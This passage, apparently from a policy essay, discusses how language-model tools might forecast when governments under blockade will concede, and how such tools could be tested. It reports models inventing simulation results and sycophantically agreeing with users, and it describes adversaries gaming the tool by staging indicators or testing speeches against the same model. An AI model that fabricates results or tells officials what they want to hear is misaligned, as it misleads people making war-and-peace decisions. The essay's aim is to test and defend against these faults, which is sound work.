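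An action by one's own side needs different treatment because it can change what the adversary does. Zlotnick's example is President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against putting strategic missiles in Cuba. Kennedy was trying to change Soviet policy, and his warnings might have made the missiles less likely. An analyst would therefore be careless to raise the odds just because Kennedy was more likely to give such warnings if missiles were coming. Similarly, sending a second aircraft carrier to a blockade is not evidence of which type of government is being blockaded, so a tool should enter the carrier as a possible change in the monthly chances.

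Evidence also goes out of date, so Schweitzer's office dropped old reports and recalculated from a fixed recent period. A change of leader calls for a bigger adjustment. If the blockaded government got a new leader after the four quiet months, before any request for mediation, the tool could move its estimate halfway back to the starting probabilities. The chance of a concession in the fifth month would then be about 15 percent instead of 11.8. The halfway point is a guess, but keeping the old estimate would mean assuming that the new leader has the same limits as the last one.

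No one should enter a probability of zero. Schweitzer points out that a single zero rules out a hypothesis whatever evidence arrives later. In October 1950, an analyst who assigned zero probability to China acting without Moscow could not have raised that estimate, however many Chinese troops appeared.

The evidence that this method improves forecasts is weak. In August 1969, six CIA analysts gave probabilities from 20 to 85 percent that the Soviet Union would attack China within a month. Fisk, in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, reports that for five of the six, the estimates calculated with this method stayed below their intuitive ones during September. The Soviet Union didn't attack, so the calculated estimates were more accurate, but any method that produced lower numbers would have looked more accurate too. Schweitzer's team also forecast mainly events that didn't happen.

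The method did make disagreements easier to examine. Fisk could see that one analyst had treated the Soviet premier's September visit to Peking as irrelevant, while another had taken it as a strong sign against war. Before the trial, analysts had accused each other of ignoring important facts.

### What to give the language model

Schweitzer's reports took at least three days to produce, which is too slow for a crisis. Language models can do most of that work in minutes. They can find relevant statements in several languages, record who said what and when, group reports that share a source, and suggest likelihoods for an analyst to check. Schweitzer repeats the elder Moltke's remark that the enemy usually takes a course nobody anticipated, and language models can also propose explanations that the analysts have missed.

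*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a division of labour like this. The model rates each item of evidence without seeing the others, and a fixed formula combines the ratings with a starting probability, whereas models usually read all the evidence and write the forecast themselves. On one subset of questions, this reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from about 18 to 9 percentage points. The gap was 16 points when the researchers stopped grouping reports from the same source, and 21 points when they removed the starting probability. A user can also delete one report and see exactly how the forecast changes.

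Across the benchmark, the Brier score improved for only three of the five models that the researchers ran in their own system, and few of the questions resembled a government's decision to concede. Rating each item alone could also be a mistake in a crisis. Zlotnick explains that troop movements would normally be alarming, but after weeks of threats they may be almost as likely in a bluff as before an invasion. The model should therefore rate related events together as one episode.

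Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, challenge the idea that language models need this much help. The models they tested updated probabilities badly when they had to answer immediately, but newer ones solved simple problems almost perfectly when they could reason first. On harder problems that required a simulation, models that couldn't run one sometimes reported made-up results. Given a programming tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct answers.

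Inconsistency between conversations is the models' most important weakness for a long crisis. When Filbry and colleagues asked related questions in separate chats, the models' probabilities contradicted each other in more than half of the scenarios in almost every test. Within a single chat, Gemini's probabilities contradicted each other in only 10 percent of scenarios. Filbry and colleagues favour looser controls on the models but still recommend keeping an explicit record of beliefs outside the conversation. Even in their harder problems, they told the models exactly how the observations were generated, which nobody knows for a cabinet under blockade.

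A statistical model should therefore store the probabilities, apply the survival model and carry the estimate from one day to the next. *Belief at Risk* (2026) describes a working example from finance. A language model judges the state of the markets from the news, and a filter combines each judgement with the previous estimate while allowing for the chance that the state has changed. The estimated probability of a crisis rose during the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, then fell again, which is plausible but doesn't show that the probabilities were accurate.

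### What users should see

The tool should give probabilities for acts that outsiders can observe by a stated date. Its output for the reef, after four months of import bans and the secret request for mediation, might begin like this. Only the first row comes from the calculations above, and the other figures are invented.

| First of these to happen between 1 and 31 May | If monthly chances are steady | If damage accumulates |
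|---|---|---|
| The holder withdraws all its ships | 18% | 37% |
| The holder fires on or boards a claimant's vessel | 8% | 15% |
| The holder publicly offers a partial withdrawal | 20% | 20% |
| None of these | 54% | 28% |

Below the table, the tool should name the decision-maker and the demand it assumed. It should give the strongest evidence against its estimate, such as a one-year fuel contract that the holder has just signed for the ships. It should also identify the report that most affects the estimate. For example, without the request for mediation, the steady estimate of a withdrawal would be 12 percent instead of 18.

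Users also need to know what would change the estimate. Suppose a soft government would be three times as likely as a moderate one, and six times as likely as a stubborn one, to cancel the next crew change. A cancellation would then raise the steady estimate to about 25 percent. Analysts should still consider whether the adversary staged the cancellation.

The tool should sometimes decline to give a number. Schweitzer's conditions for using the method are a good start: the possible outcomes must be distinct and specific, information must be fairly plentiful, and the event must be of a kind that gives advance signs. A question about "Iran's breaking point" fails the first condition until someone specifies the demand. The tool should also decline when it can't tell who makes the decision and the answer depends on it, or when equally reasonable starting probabilities would support opposite policies.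 It can still list the evidence and explain what is missing.

### Are such numbers falsely precise?

The "18 percent" is based on someone's guesses about the starting probabilities, the monthly chances and the likelihoods, though it sounds like a measurement. Before the request for mediation, the steady estimate for the fifth month was 11.8 percent. It would have been 17 percent if the analyst had started with 70, 20 and 10 percent for the three types, and 8 percent with 30, 30 and 40. The decimal place in 11.8 is therefore meaningless, and a tool should show whole numbers with the range that other reasonable assumptions would produce.

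A tool that replaced the number with a word would still rely on the guesses. Zlotnick replied to the critics that analysts who write in words disagree just as much, but the words hide their disagreement. Two officials could both call a concession "unlikely" when one means 8 percent and the other means 37 percent.

Expressing probabilities in words also discards information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017), Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts into categories like those that verbal terms convey, including the terms recommended for intelligence analysts. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. In an email quoted by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, accepted that worries about false precision can be real, but said that the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters lose the most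 from rounding. Friedman noted that precision helped especially with very rare events.

Replacing a precise probability with a coarser one usually makes a single forecast only slightly less accurate. If a 3 percent chance and an 18 percent chance both become 10 percent, and the original figures were right, the expected Brier scores worsen by about 0.005 and 0.006 respectively. But the difference between 3 and 18 percent could determine whether a leader decides to risk a nuclear war.

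The tournament is strong evidence that experienced forecasters convey more information with numbers than with words. It is much weaker evidence that this holds for estimates of breaking points, because its forecasters soon found out whether they were right and could learn from the results. Nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting when governments under blockade will concede.

Numerical probabilities also affect the people who use them. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports experiments in which national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information, contrary to critics' fears. But when the professionals had to produce the numbers themselves, they became more overconfident, particularly the least accurate among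 them. The analysts who supply a tool's starting probabilities and likelihoods also produce the numbers themselves, so the tool should ask them for ranges and check how much the forecast depends on each guess.

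## How could such a tool be tested?

A tester has to check the tool's predictions about acts that outsiders can see, because an adversary's real resolve stays hidden even after a crisis ends. There are few such acts to check, and wars that a threat prevented leave no record. The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16*, the latest edition of a widely used dataset, covers 512 international crises from 1918 to 2021, or about five a year.

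One result also proves little about the quality of a judgement. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) gives the example of a general who sees a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and loses it. The general may have judged badly or had bad luck. The usual solution is to score many judgements together, but Friedman points out that important events in national security are rare, officials seldom state probabilities, and the most important judgements are often secret.

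### Back-testing on past crises

In a back-test, the tool forecasts a past event using only the information available beforehand. For Korea, a tester could collect the cables, intercepts and intelligence reports that had reached Washington by 12 October 1950, then ask the tool for the chance that China would send a large force into Korea by the end of the year. The tester could choose cases from the crisis dataset, to avoid picking only famous failures, and get the evidence from declassified files.

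Those files may contain hindsight even if every document has the right date. Historians tend to quote the warnings that came true, so a file assembled from histories of the Korean War would make China's intentions look clearer than they did at the time. Where possible, the tester should use everything an agency received in a given week, including reports that turned out to be wrong or irrelevant.

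The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of asking whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A forecaster that knows it is being tested in 2025 can work out that she didn't, because otherwise nobody could score the question yet. Similarly, if a test contains only famous surprises, a tool can do well by always predicting a surprise. The Korean test should therefore also ask whether China would invade Formosa or Indochina in 1950, which it didn't.

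Back-tests are most useful for the parts of a tool that have no built-in information about how the crises ended, such as a survival model or a formula for combining evidence. The tool's designers know the outcomes, so someone else should choose half of the cases and withhold them until the rules are final. If a tenth of the 512 crises involved a clear demand backed by continuing punishment, the final test would have about 25 such cases.

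### When the model already knows the outcome

A language model has probably read many accounts of China's intervention in Korea. Removing later documents from the file doesn't remove them from the model's training. This problem is called temporal leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe its effect with a simple formula:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

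The honest forecast is the one the model would have made without knowing the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and w is how far the model's memory of the outcome moves its forecast towards that value.

Suppose the honest forecast of Chinese intervention is 10 percent. Its Brier score is (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81. If w is 0.5, the forecast rises to 55 percent and the score falls to 0.20, which is 75 percent of the improvement that perfect memory would give. On an easy question, where the honest forecast was 90 percent and the event happened, the score is already 0.01, so memory can barely improve it. Leakage therefore exaggerates a tool's accuracy most on surprises, which are the cases a government most wants it to get right.

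Zhang and Stadie tested this by training two copies of a model on almost the same text, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, but only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. Training on a single document with the outcome improved the average Brier score by about 0.01, and training on 64 improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the improvement was 13 times larger on the hardest fifth of questions than on the easiest fifth. The formula overstated the effect on the hardest questions, though, because the model made less use of the documents there.

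Testers often look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check doesn't work. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after the cutoff, so the answers couldn't have been in the training data, and four still did significantly better on the older questions. Models have more information about the period just before their cutoff, and that information gradually goes out of date. Without an outside reference, no amount of back-test data can separate this effect from leakage.

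One way to test for leakage is to look for a sudden jump in accuracy at the model's exact cutoff date, which leakage should produce. Another is to compare the model with a similar one that can't have seen the outcomes. Using these methods, Zhang and Stadie found a jump for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. They found no significant leakage in five other models that had looked suspicious, though their tests could have missed small amounts.

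Neither method helps much with old crises. Every leading model's cutoff is decades after 1950, so there is no jump to look for, and a model trained on nothing about the Korean War would probably differ from a modern one in other ways too. Recent crises are too few to test on instead. The GPT-5.5 result relied on 399 questions that resolved within 90 days of the cutoff, but only two or three new crises begin in that much time.

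Telling the model to ignore what happened later doesn't work either, because models can't reliably judge which of their own knowledge dates from before the cutoff, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026). The paper proposes splitting the model's explanation into claims, checking the date of each and making the model try again if any dates from after the cutoff. This would catch an explanation that mentions the Chinese offensive of November 1950, but it might miss a case where knowledge of the offensive raised the forecast from 10 to 55 percent and the explanation cited only facts available in October.

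A simple way to check whether a model remembers a case is to give it only the countries and the date and ask what happened next. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) uses such probes on economic outcomes and warns against assuming that an ignorant reader would be right half the time, so the tester needs to compare the model with readers who can't know the outcome. Disguising the case is also hard. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), every model could name most of the clinical trials in the test by their registry numbers. A model that can do this will probably recognise the Cuban missile crisis under invented names.

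Searching the web during a back-test adds another source of leakage. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 questions and more than 73,000 retrieved pages, and found that they routinely let through information from after the cutoff date. It recommends saving copies of web pages and recording when each was saved.

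Testers should therefore treat a language model's back-test result as an upper limit on its ability. If a model trained on accounts of what happened still gives China a 5 percent chance of intervening, something is badly wrong with the model or its instructions. The tester learns almost nothing from an estimate of 80 percent, because the model may be recalling the outcome.

### Models trained only on old text

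The cleanest solution is to test a model that has never read about the outcome. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained one on English texts from 1700 to 1913, so a tester could show it the diplomatic telegrams of July 1914 and ask whether Russia would fight for Serbia. Teaching such a model to answer questions can give it modern knowledge, because developers usually use answers written by people or newer models. Luo and colleagues took the answers from the old texts and limited their wording to words from the source passage and a short list of common words.

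Even careful filtering lets some later facts through. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model trained on text from before 1931 that still picked up some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, perhaps because old books had modern introductions or the wrong dates. The model doesn't simply repeat history, though. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that its answers express doubt that there will be a second world war.

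These models are also much weaker than current ones. On a test of easy science questions, Luo and colleagues' model got 43 percent right, while a modern model with little more than half as many parameters got 77 percent. Some of those questions may be unfair to a model from 1913, but when Levine and colleagues compared their 1930 model with a twin trained on modern web text, removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 closed only about half of the gap between the two. According to *Chronologic* (2026), recent reasoning models outperformed the 1930 model even at most tasks that involve representing the past.

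Crises since 2000 are easier to cover. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, so the 2021 version could forecast Ukraine's resistance without having been trained on accounts of it. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents another family, including a model with a 1999 cutoff, and suggests comparing such models with ordinary ones of similar size to see how much hindsight helps. The choice of models is poor for Korea in 1950, Vietnam in 1965 and the Falklands in 1982. One family that Luo and colleagues mention stops at 1946, others start around 2000, and only some very small models fall in between.

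A date-limited model may forecast badly because it is small rather than because its training data excludes the outcome. Its score is therefore a cautious lower limit on how well a modern model could forecast without hindsight, and the modern model's own back-test gives the upper limit. These limits may be too far apart to be of much use in judging the tool.

### Forecasting acts that haven't happened yet

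A model can't remember the future, so the best evidence comes from live forecasts. The tool could estimate the chance that a blockaded government will accept a named demand within three, six and twelve months, then wait. Suppose the government accepts in the eighth month:

| Accepts the demand within | Tool's forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | No (0) | 0.01 |
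| 6 months | 25% | No (0) | 0.0625 |
| 12 months | 40% | Yes (1) | 0.36 |

The three errors average to a Brier score of 0.14. Always answering 50 percent would have scored 0.25, and a more sceptical forecaster who gave 5, 10 and 20 percent would have scored 0.22. But the sceptic would have scored better if the government had held out for the whole year, so one crisis can't settle which forecaster is better.

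Fifty questions are also too few to measure a tool's accuracy precisely. If a tool gets 70 percent of them right, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 points. The 95 percent margin is roughly twice that, so the tool's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 83 percent. Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way would take more than 320 questions.

That calculation assumes that the questions are independent. If a tool answered ten questions about each of five crises, its answers within a crisis would tend to be right or wrong together, because a tool that misreads a government will probably misread it on all ten. If results within a crisis have a correlation of 0.5, the 50 questions provide only about as much information as nine independent ones, and the margin grows to around 30 points. Testers should therefore count crises as well as questions.

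The test questions must be precise. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), about 20 percent of the numerical forecasts had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the analysts hadn't defined the event clearly enough. To avoid this problem, the tester should ask whether Iran will announce that it will ship its enriched uranium abroad, rather than whether it will "make concessions". The tester should also decide in advance how to score censored cases, such as a blockade that ends before anyone concedes.

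A low Brier score can mislead when the event is rare. Suppose 10 percent of governments under pressure concede within six months. A forecaster who always says 10 percent scores 0.09, which looks excellent but requires no knowledge of any particular government. Suppose a tool instead gives 60 percent to every government that goes on to concede and 35 percent to every one that doesn't. It ranks the governments perfectly but scores 0.13, which is worse than the constant forecast. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* warns of the same problem with clinical trials, about three quarters of which run to completion.

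### How accurate are people?

A government deciding whether to use the tool needs to know how well its own staff do without it. The two largest studies of this have very different results.

Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports written between 2005 and 2011. The analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent 94 percent of the time. Their Brier score was 0.074, better than the 0.240 they would have scored by always giving the overall frequency of the events. But the analysts were too cautious. Making every forecast more extreme, so that 75 percent became about 92 percent, reduced the average gap between forecasts and frequencies from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points.

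Friedman surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, who made over 60,000 judgements. Statements they rated 90 percent likely to be true were true only 57 percent of the time, and when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and most of them would have done better by answering 50 percent to everything.

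The officials did know something, because statements they thought more likely were true more often, but they were far too certain. Friedman gave some of them two minutes of reading about earlier participants' overconfidence. Their score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who hadn't read it, a real improvement but still worse than answering 50 percent every time.

The studies probably got different results because they measured different things. The Canadian analysts wrote considered reports on subjects they followed professionally and chose what to forecast, including some fairly safe predictions, such as that two countries were very unlikely to start a war within six months. The officials in Friedman's study gave quick answers to questions someone else had chosen, mostly about current facts. They were even more overconfident on his forecasting questions, though he could not ensure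 that those were as hard as the factual ones.

Neither score is a suitable pass mark for estimates of resolve. A score of 0.074 was outstanding on the Canadian questions but would be only slightly better than the constant forecast in the example where concessions were rare. The tool and the analysts therefore have to answer the same questions on the same day. Any correction for caution or overconfidence must be based on their own record, because the adjustment that helped the Canadians would have made the estimates of Friedman's officials less accurate.

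### AI forecasters and superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems' scores on its benchmark had become statistically indistinguishable from theirs. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events.

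Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison relies on a record that hasn't been updated since. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the result, but the institute itself acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this gap gets less reliable over time.

A forecasting tournament run by the platform Metaculus avoids this problem because people and AI systems answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. The four best individual forecasters in summer 2026 were still human.

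These results are much better evidence than earlier claims that AI had beaten superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that those claims relied on back-tests, and that many of the papers reported leakage problems. On ordinary public questions, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people.

It is less clear how much of this skill would carry over to a secret crisis. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on its market questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had scored worse than they would have by copying that price, and that none had clearly done better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A cabinet's private limit on lost exports has no market price, or only one set by people who know less than the intelligence agencies do. A crisis tool therefore needs its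 own test, even if its underlying model is excellent at forecasting elections.

### Stress tests

Testers can find some faults without waiting for outcomes by changing the tool's inputs and checking how its estimates change. Rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. Jensen and colleagues found that models often gave inconsistent answers on their benchmark, and they recommend repeating every question, shuffling the options and adding "none of the above". When they added that choice, models picked it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation, often to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. They also cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. Testers should therefore give a tool that reads foreign reports the same evidence in both the original language and translation.

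The results of swapping country names are harder to interpret. If North Korea holds the reef instead of Norway, the estimate may change for good reasons, because the name carries information about the government. The tester can ask the tool which facts justify the change, then write those facts into both versions of the file. If the estimates still differ, the name itself is probably affecting them.

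A tester should also plant false reports. In the earlier example, a secret request for mediation raised the chance that a blockaded government would concede in the fifth month from 12 to 18 percent. A government of the soft type has a 30 percent chance of conceding in any month. If three agencies pass on the same request and the tool counts it three times, it will put the chance that the government is the soft type at 81 percent and the chance that it concedes in the fifth month at 26 percent. When the tester marks the request as a forgery, the estimated chance of concession should return to 12 percent. A language model that has written two pages about the government's growing desperation may not lower its estimate that far.

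Another quick check is to ask the tool, in separate conversations, for the chance that the holder will withdraw by May and the chance that it won't. The two answers should add up to 100 percent. When Friedman asked some officials for the chance that a statement was true and others for the chance that its opposite was, the average answers added up to 110 percent, because people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false.

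A tool can pass all of these checks and still be inaccurate. One that gives every government a 10 percent chance of conceding, whatever the evidence, would be stable. The tester should therefore also try changes that ought to affect the estimate, such as a new leader or a smaller demand, and write down beforehand which way each should move it.

### What expert review can establish

In the George Mason war game, Wolfe used attachés and Russia experts in place of real Russian officials to judge whether ChatGPT's behaviour was plausible. The reviewers helped find gaps, noticing, for example, that ChatGPT's proposal for a UN conference on the Arctic environment served no obvious Russian aim. Their concerns differed widely on some points, so one or two reviewers could easily miss something.

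Experts can only compare a forecast with what they already believe. In early February 2022, a panel of American military analysts would probably have approved a forecast that Kyiv would fall within days and dismissed the correct one as implausible. A tool trained to satisfy that panel would have copied its mistake.

Testers could check the panel's judgment by mixing real decisions from little-known crises, with the names changed, into the forecasts it reviews. If the experts call 30 percent of the real decisions unrealistic, their rejection of the tool's forecast is only weak evidence against it.

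### A sequence of tests

The quickest tests should come first, because they can catch basic faults, such as counting the same report three times, before anyone spends a year on live forecasts. The pass marks below are suggestions, and a government could reasonably choose others. It should set them before seeing any results and have someone other than the developer write the questions.

| Test | Comparison | Pass mark |
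|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | The tool's own estimate before the change | At least 95 of 100 harmless changes move it by less than 5 points; repeated reports move it by less than 1 |
| Expert review | Assessments that analysts wrote without the tool | No missing decision-maker or demand that would move the estimate by more than 5 points |
| Back-test of the fixed rules | The overall rate of concession in the cases used to set the rules | A lower Brier score on crises the designers haven't seen |
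| Sealed live forecasts | The overall rate, a forecast of no change, and the average of several analysts | A Brier score at least 0.02 better than each |
| Trial with analysts | Similar analysts working without the tool | Better scores and no increase in overconfidence |

In the fourth test, policymakers should not see the forecasts until the questions have resolved. Otherwise, a forecast that a government will hold out against a blockade could lead them to lift it, and no one would learn whether the forecast was right.

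That test is also by far the slowest. Suppose the gap between the tool's squared error and the analysts' typically varies by about 0.15 from one question to the next. An 80 percent chance of detecting an average improvement of 0.02 would then require around 440 independent questions. With five crises a year and one question per crisis, collecting them would take 88 years. Detecting an improvement of 0.05 would take about 70 questions, or 14 years.

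A practical test would include many smaller disputes, such as tariffs, fishing bans, border closures and detained citizens, in which one government demands something and another has to decide how long to resist. There may be hundreds of these in a year. Skill at predicting them might not carry over to wars, so the tester should report scores for violent and non-violent disputes separately. Users should trust the tool less in a war until it has a record of predicting wars.

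Language models also change faster than the test can finish. A developer may replace a model several times in a year, and the new model's training data may cover the disputes that the old one had to forecast, so the government can't simply reuse the old test. It could instead keep the old model running and have both models forecast the same new disputes.

Until a tool passes the fourth test, a government could use it to find documents, group reports that share a source and list what would change an analyst's mind. The government should leave the tool's percentages out of briefings for leaders, because no one would know whether they were more accurate than giving the same percentage in every case.

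## How could leaders and adversaries distort the estimate?

A tool that passes every test could still mislead a government, because officials choose what to ask it and what to do with its answers, and the adversary controls much of the evidence that goes into it.

### Do officials defer to machines?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was their own country's or an enemy's. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After AI advice, participants with the least background in AI switched about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent of the time for those with some background and 16 percent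 for those with the most.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. After adjustment for differences such as knowledge of AI, the cadets had about an 8 percent chance of following the AI's wrong advice in the easier rounds, compared with about 18 percent for the civilians.

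But the cadets were no better at accepting good advice. In the easier rounds where the AI contradicted a person's first answer, cadets rejected a correct correction about 44 percent of the time, and civilians about 45 percent. This opposite failure, called algorithm aversion, can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

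Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training". That is sensible if the description is true, but a supplier could use the same description to win officers' trust in poorly tested estimates of resolve.

Israeli personnel were wary of AI too. In one study, 2,015 of them used a replica of a real targeting system (abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). One of the researchers, Shereshevsky, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the system than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference.

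None of these experiments asked anyone to judge resolve, which is much harder to check than the shape of an aircraft's wings. That difficulty could make officials either rely on the machine more or dismiss it more readily. Christopher Whyte's two crisis simulations with military and policy professionals came closer to the problem. The VCU Wilder School reports that participants behaved much as usual when AI was only an aid, but hesitated and asked for more intelligence when it had the authority to decide.

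### Shopping for an answer

Leaders can also reject or change an estimate. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) describes a case from March 2005, when Curlee was a junior analyst in Baghdad. A general sat down at her laptop and deleted a graph that showed attacks rising. He said he was about to speak to the president and told her to print the rest, which she did.

Curlee thinks this kind of direct manipulation may be the rarest, because it leaves evidence. Leaders can instead hint at the answer they want by repeating a question, choose raw reports that suit them, or punish analysts. In 2025, the White House asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang to invade the United States. The council concluded that the government hadn't. After the council's acting chair resisted pressure to "rethink" this, the director of national intelligence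 removed him. The administration says it is restoring objectivity, and Curlee accepts that its review of an older assessment of Russia found real problems.

Software would make it much easier to shop for a favorable estimate, because a leader can ask again without firing anyone. Suppose that each time an aide rewords or reruns a question, there is a 20 percent chance that the tool will rate a concession as more likely than not. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one such answer is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. The aide can then show the president only that answer.

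The aide could also try another model. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that models varied widely in how much escalation they recommended. A tool should therefore log every question and answer, and a briefing should show the whole range of answers.

### Models that agree with the person asking

Some leaders won't need to shop around for an estimate they like, because language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as naming a cat or choosing a job. When the user claimed to have settled on an option before asking whether it was the better choice, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by an average of 24 percentage points across all 106.

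Newer models often resist more obvious requests for approval. Compared with when the user asked a neutral question, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often when the user ended with "right?" but 14 points more often when the user ended with "maybe?" A developer who tested only "right?" could wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

An official who tells the tool that Iran is about to give in, then asks for the odds, may get an estimate that partly reflects his own opinion. Analysts can reduce this risk by using fixed wording and keeping the official's views out of the prompt.

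Sycophantic advice can still be useful. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants made choices in 30 kinds of task, some after talking to an AI. The AI gave 63 percent more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet participants who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without the AI. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had expected them to move further apart.

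Conlon and Schwardmann think that participants picked up useful information and discounted the flattery. Participants became slightly more accurate on questions with correct answers, but they also became more confident, even on questions without correct answers. There are few facts to learn about an adversary's resolve, so the increase in confidence could be larger than any gain in accuracy.

### Can AI challenge groupthink?

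For *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) brought experts together to discuss a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They concluded that an AI adviser could question a group's assumptions and suggest options the group had missed, but that officials might be reluctant to contradict the AI. One expert compared using such an adviser to having Henry Kissinger at the table.

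The best evidence that AI can help comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), in which 138 groups of three chose between job candidates. Each member had information that the others lacked, so the group had to share it to find the best candidate. Without help, 33 percent of groups agreed on the best candidate, compared with 57 percent when a language model summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and played devil's advocate. The model didn't have the answer, so it must have helped by improving the discussion, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of its three roles.

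People who have to play devil's advocate often argue weakly for views they don't hold, according to research reviewed in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026). A language model doesn't have that difficulty, but its objections may not change decisions much. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior participant felt less isolated when an AI also disagreed with the group, though the effect on decisions was subtle.

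Crisis committees tend to start with high estimates of an adversary's resolve and revise them too little. A facilitator might help by bringing up evidence that members have neglected. Replacing the committee with a panel of AI models looks like a bad idea. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that enlarging a panel of AI judges from three to seven did not make it more accurate. In panels without diversity, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs.

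### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis explained how an adversary can manipulate what observers see, and he distinguished signals from indices. A signal, such as a diplomatic note, has a meaning that both sides understand, and a liar can send it as easily as an honest government can. An index is behaviour that observers trust because it seems hard to manipulate and closely tied to what a government can or will do. Examples include a private message that spies intercept and a campaign for blood donors, which the KGB treated as an index in the 1980s.

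Unlike a costly signal, an index may be cheap to fake once a bluffer knows that someone is watching it.

Suppose the claimant's tool tracks fuel contracts for the holder's ships at the reef. Resolved governments sign one-year contracts 60 percent of the time. Irresolute governments, which expect to withdraw soon, sign them 10 percent of the time. If the analyst initially estimates a 40 percent chance that the holder is resolved, seeing a one-year contract raises that estimate to 80 percent.

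The holder then learns which indicators the tool tracks. An irresolute holder can now sign a contract with a secret clause that lets it cancel for a small fee. If resolute and irresolute holders both sign 90 percent of the time, a contract provides no information and the estimate should stay at 40 percent, but a tool that still uses the old figures will raise it to 80. If the holder stages three such indicators and the tool treats them as independent, the estimate will reach 99 percent. An analyst who thinks there is a one in four chance that the holder knows about the tool should raise the estimate only to 60 percent after the first contract.

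If the tool uses a publicly available language model, the holder could distort the estimate without a spy by running drafts of a speech through the same model and delivering the one it rates most determined. A government planning a surprise attack could use the same method to look weak.

An adversary could also signal that it is committed to escalating by handing some of its decisions to AI and publicising that it has done so. In the Taiwan exercise, China had removed humans from some of its decisions, and the experts found it hard to judge its intentions because they couldn't tell whether a person or a machine had chosen its moves.

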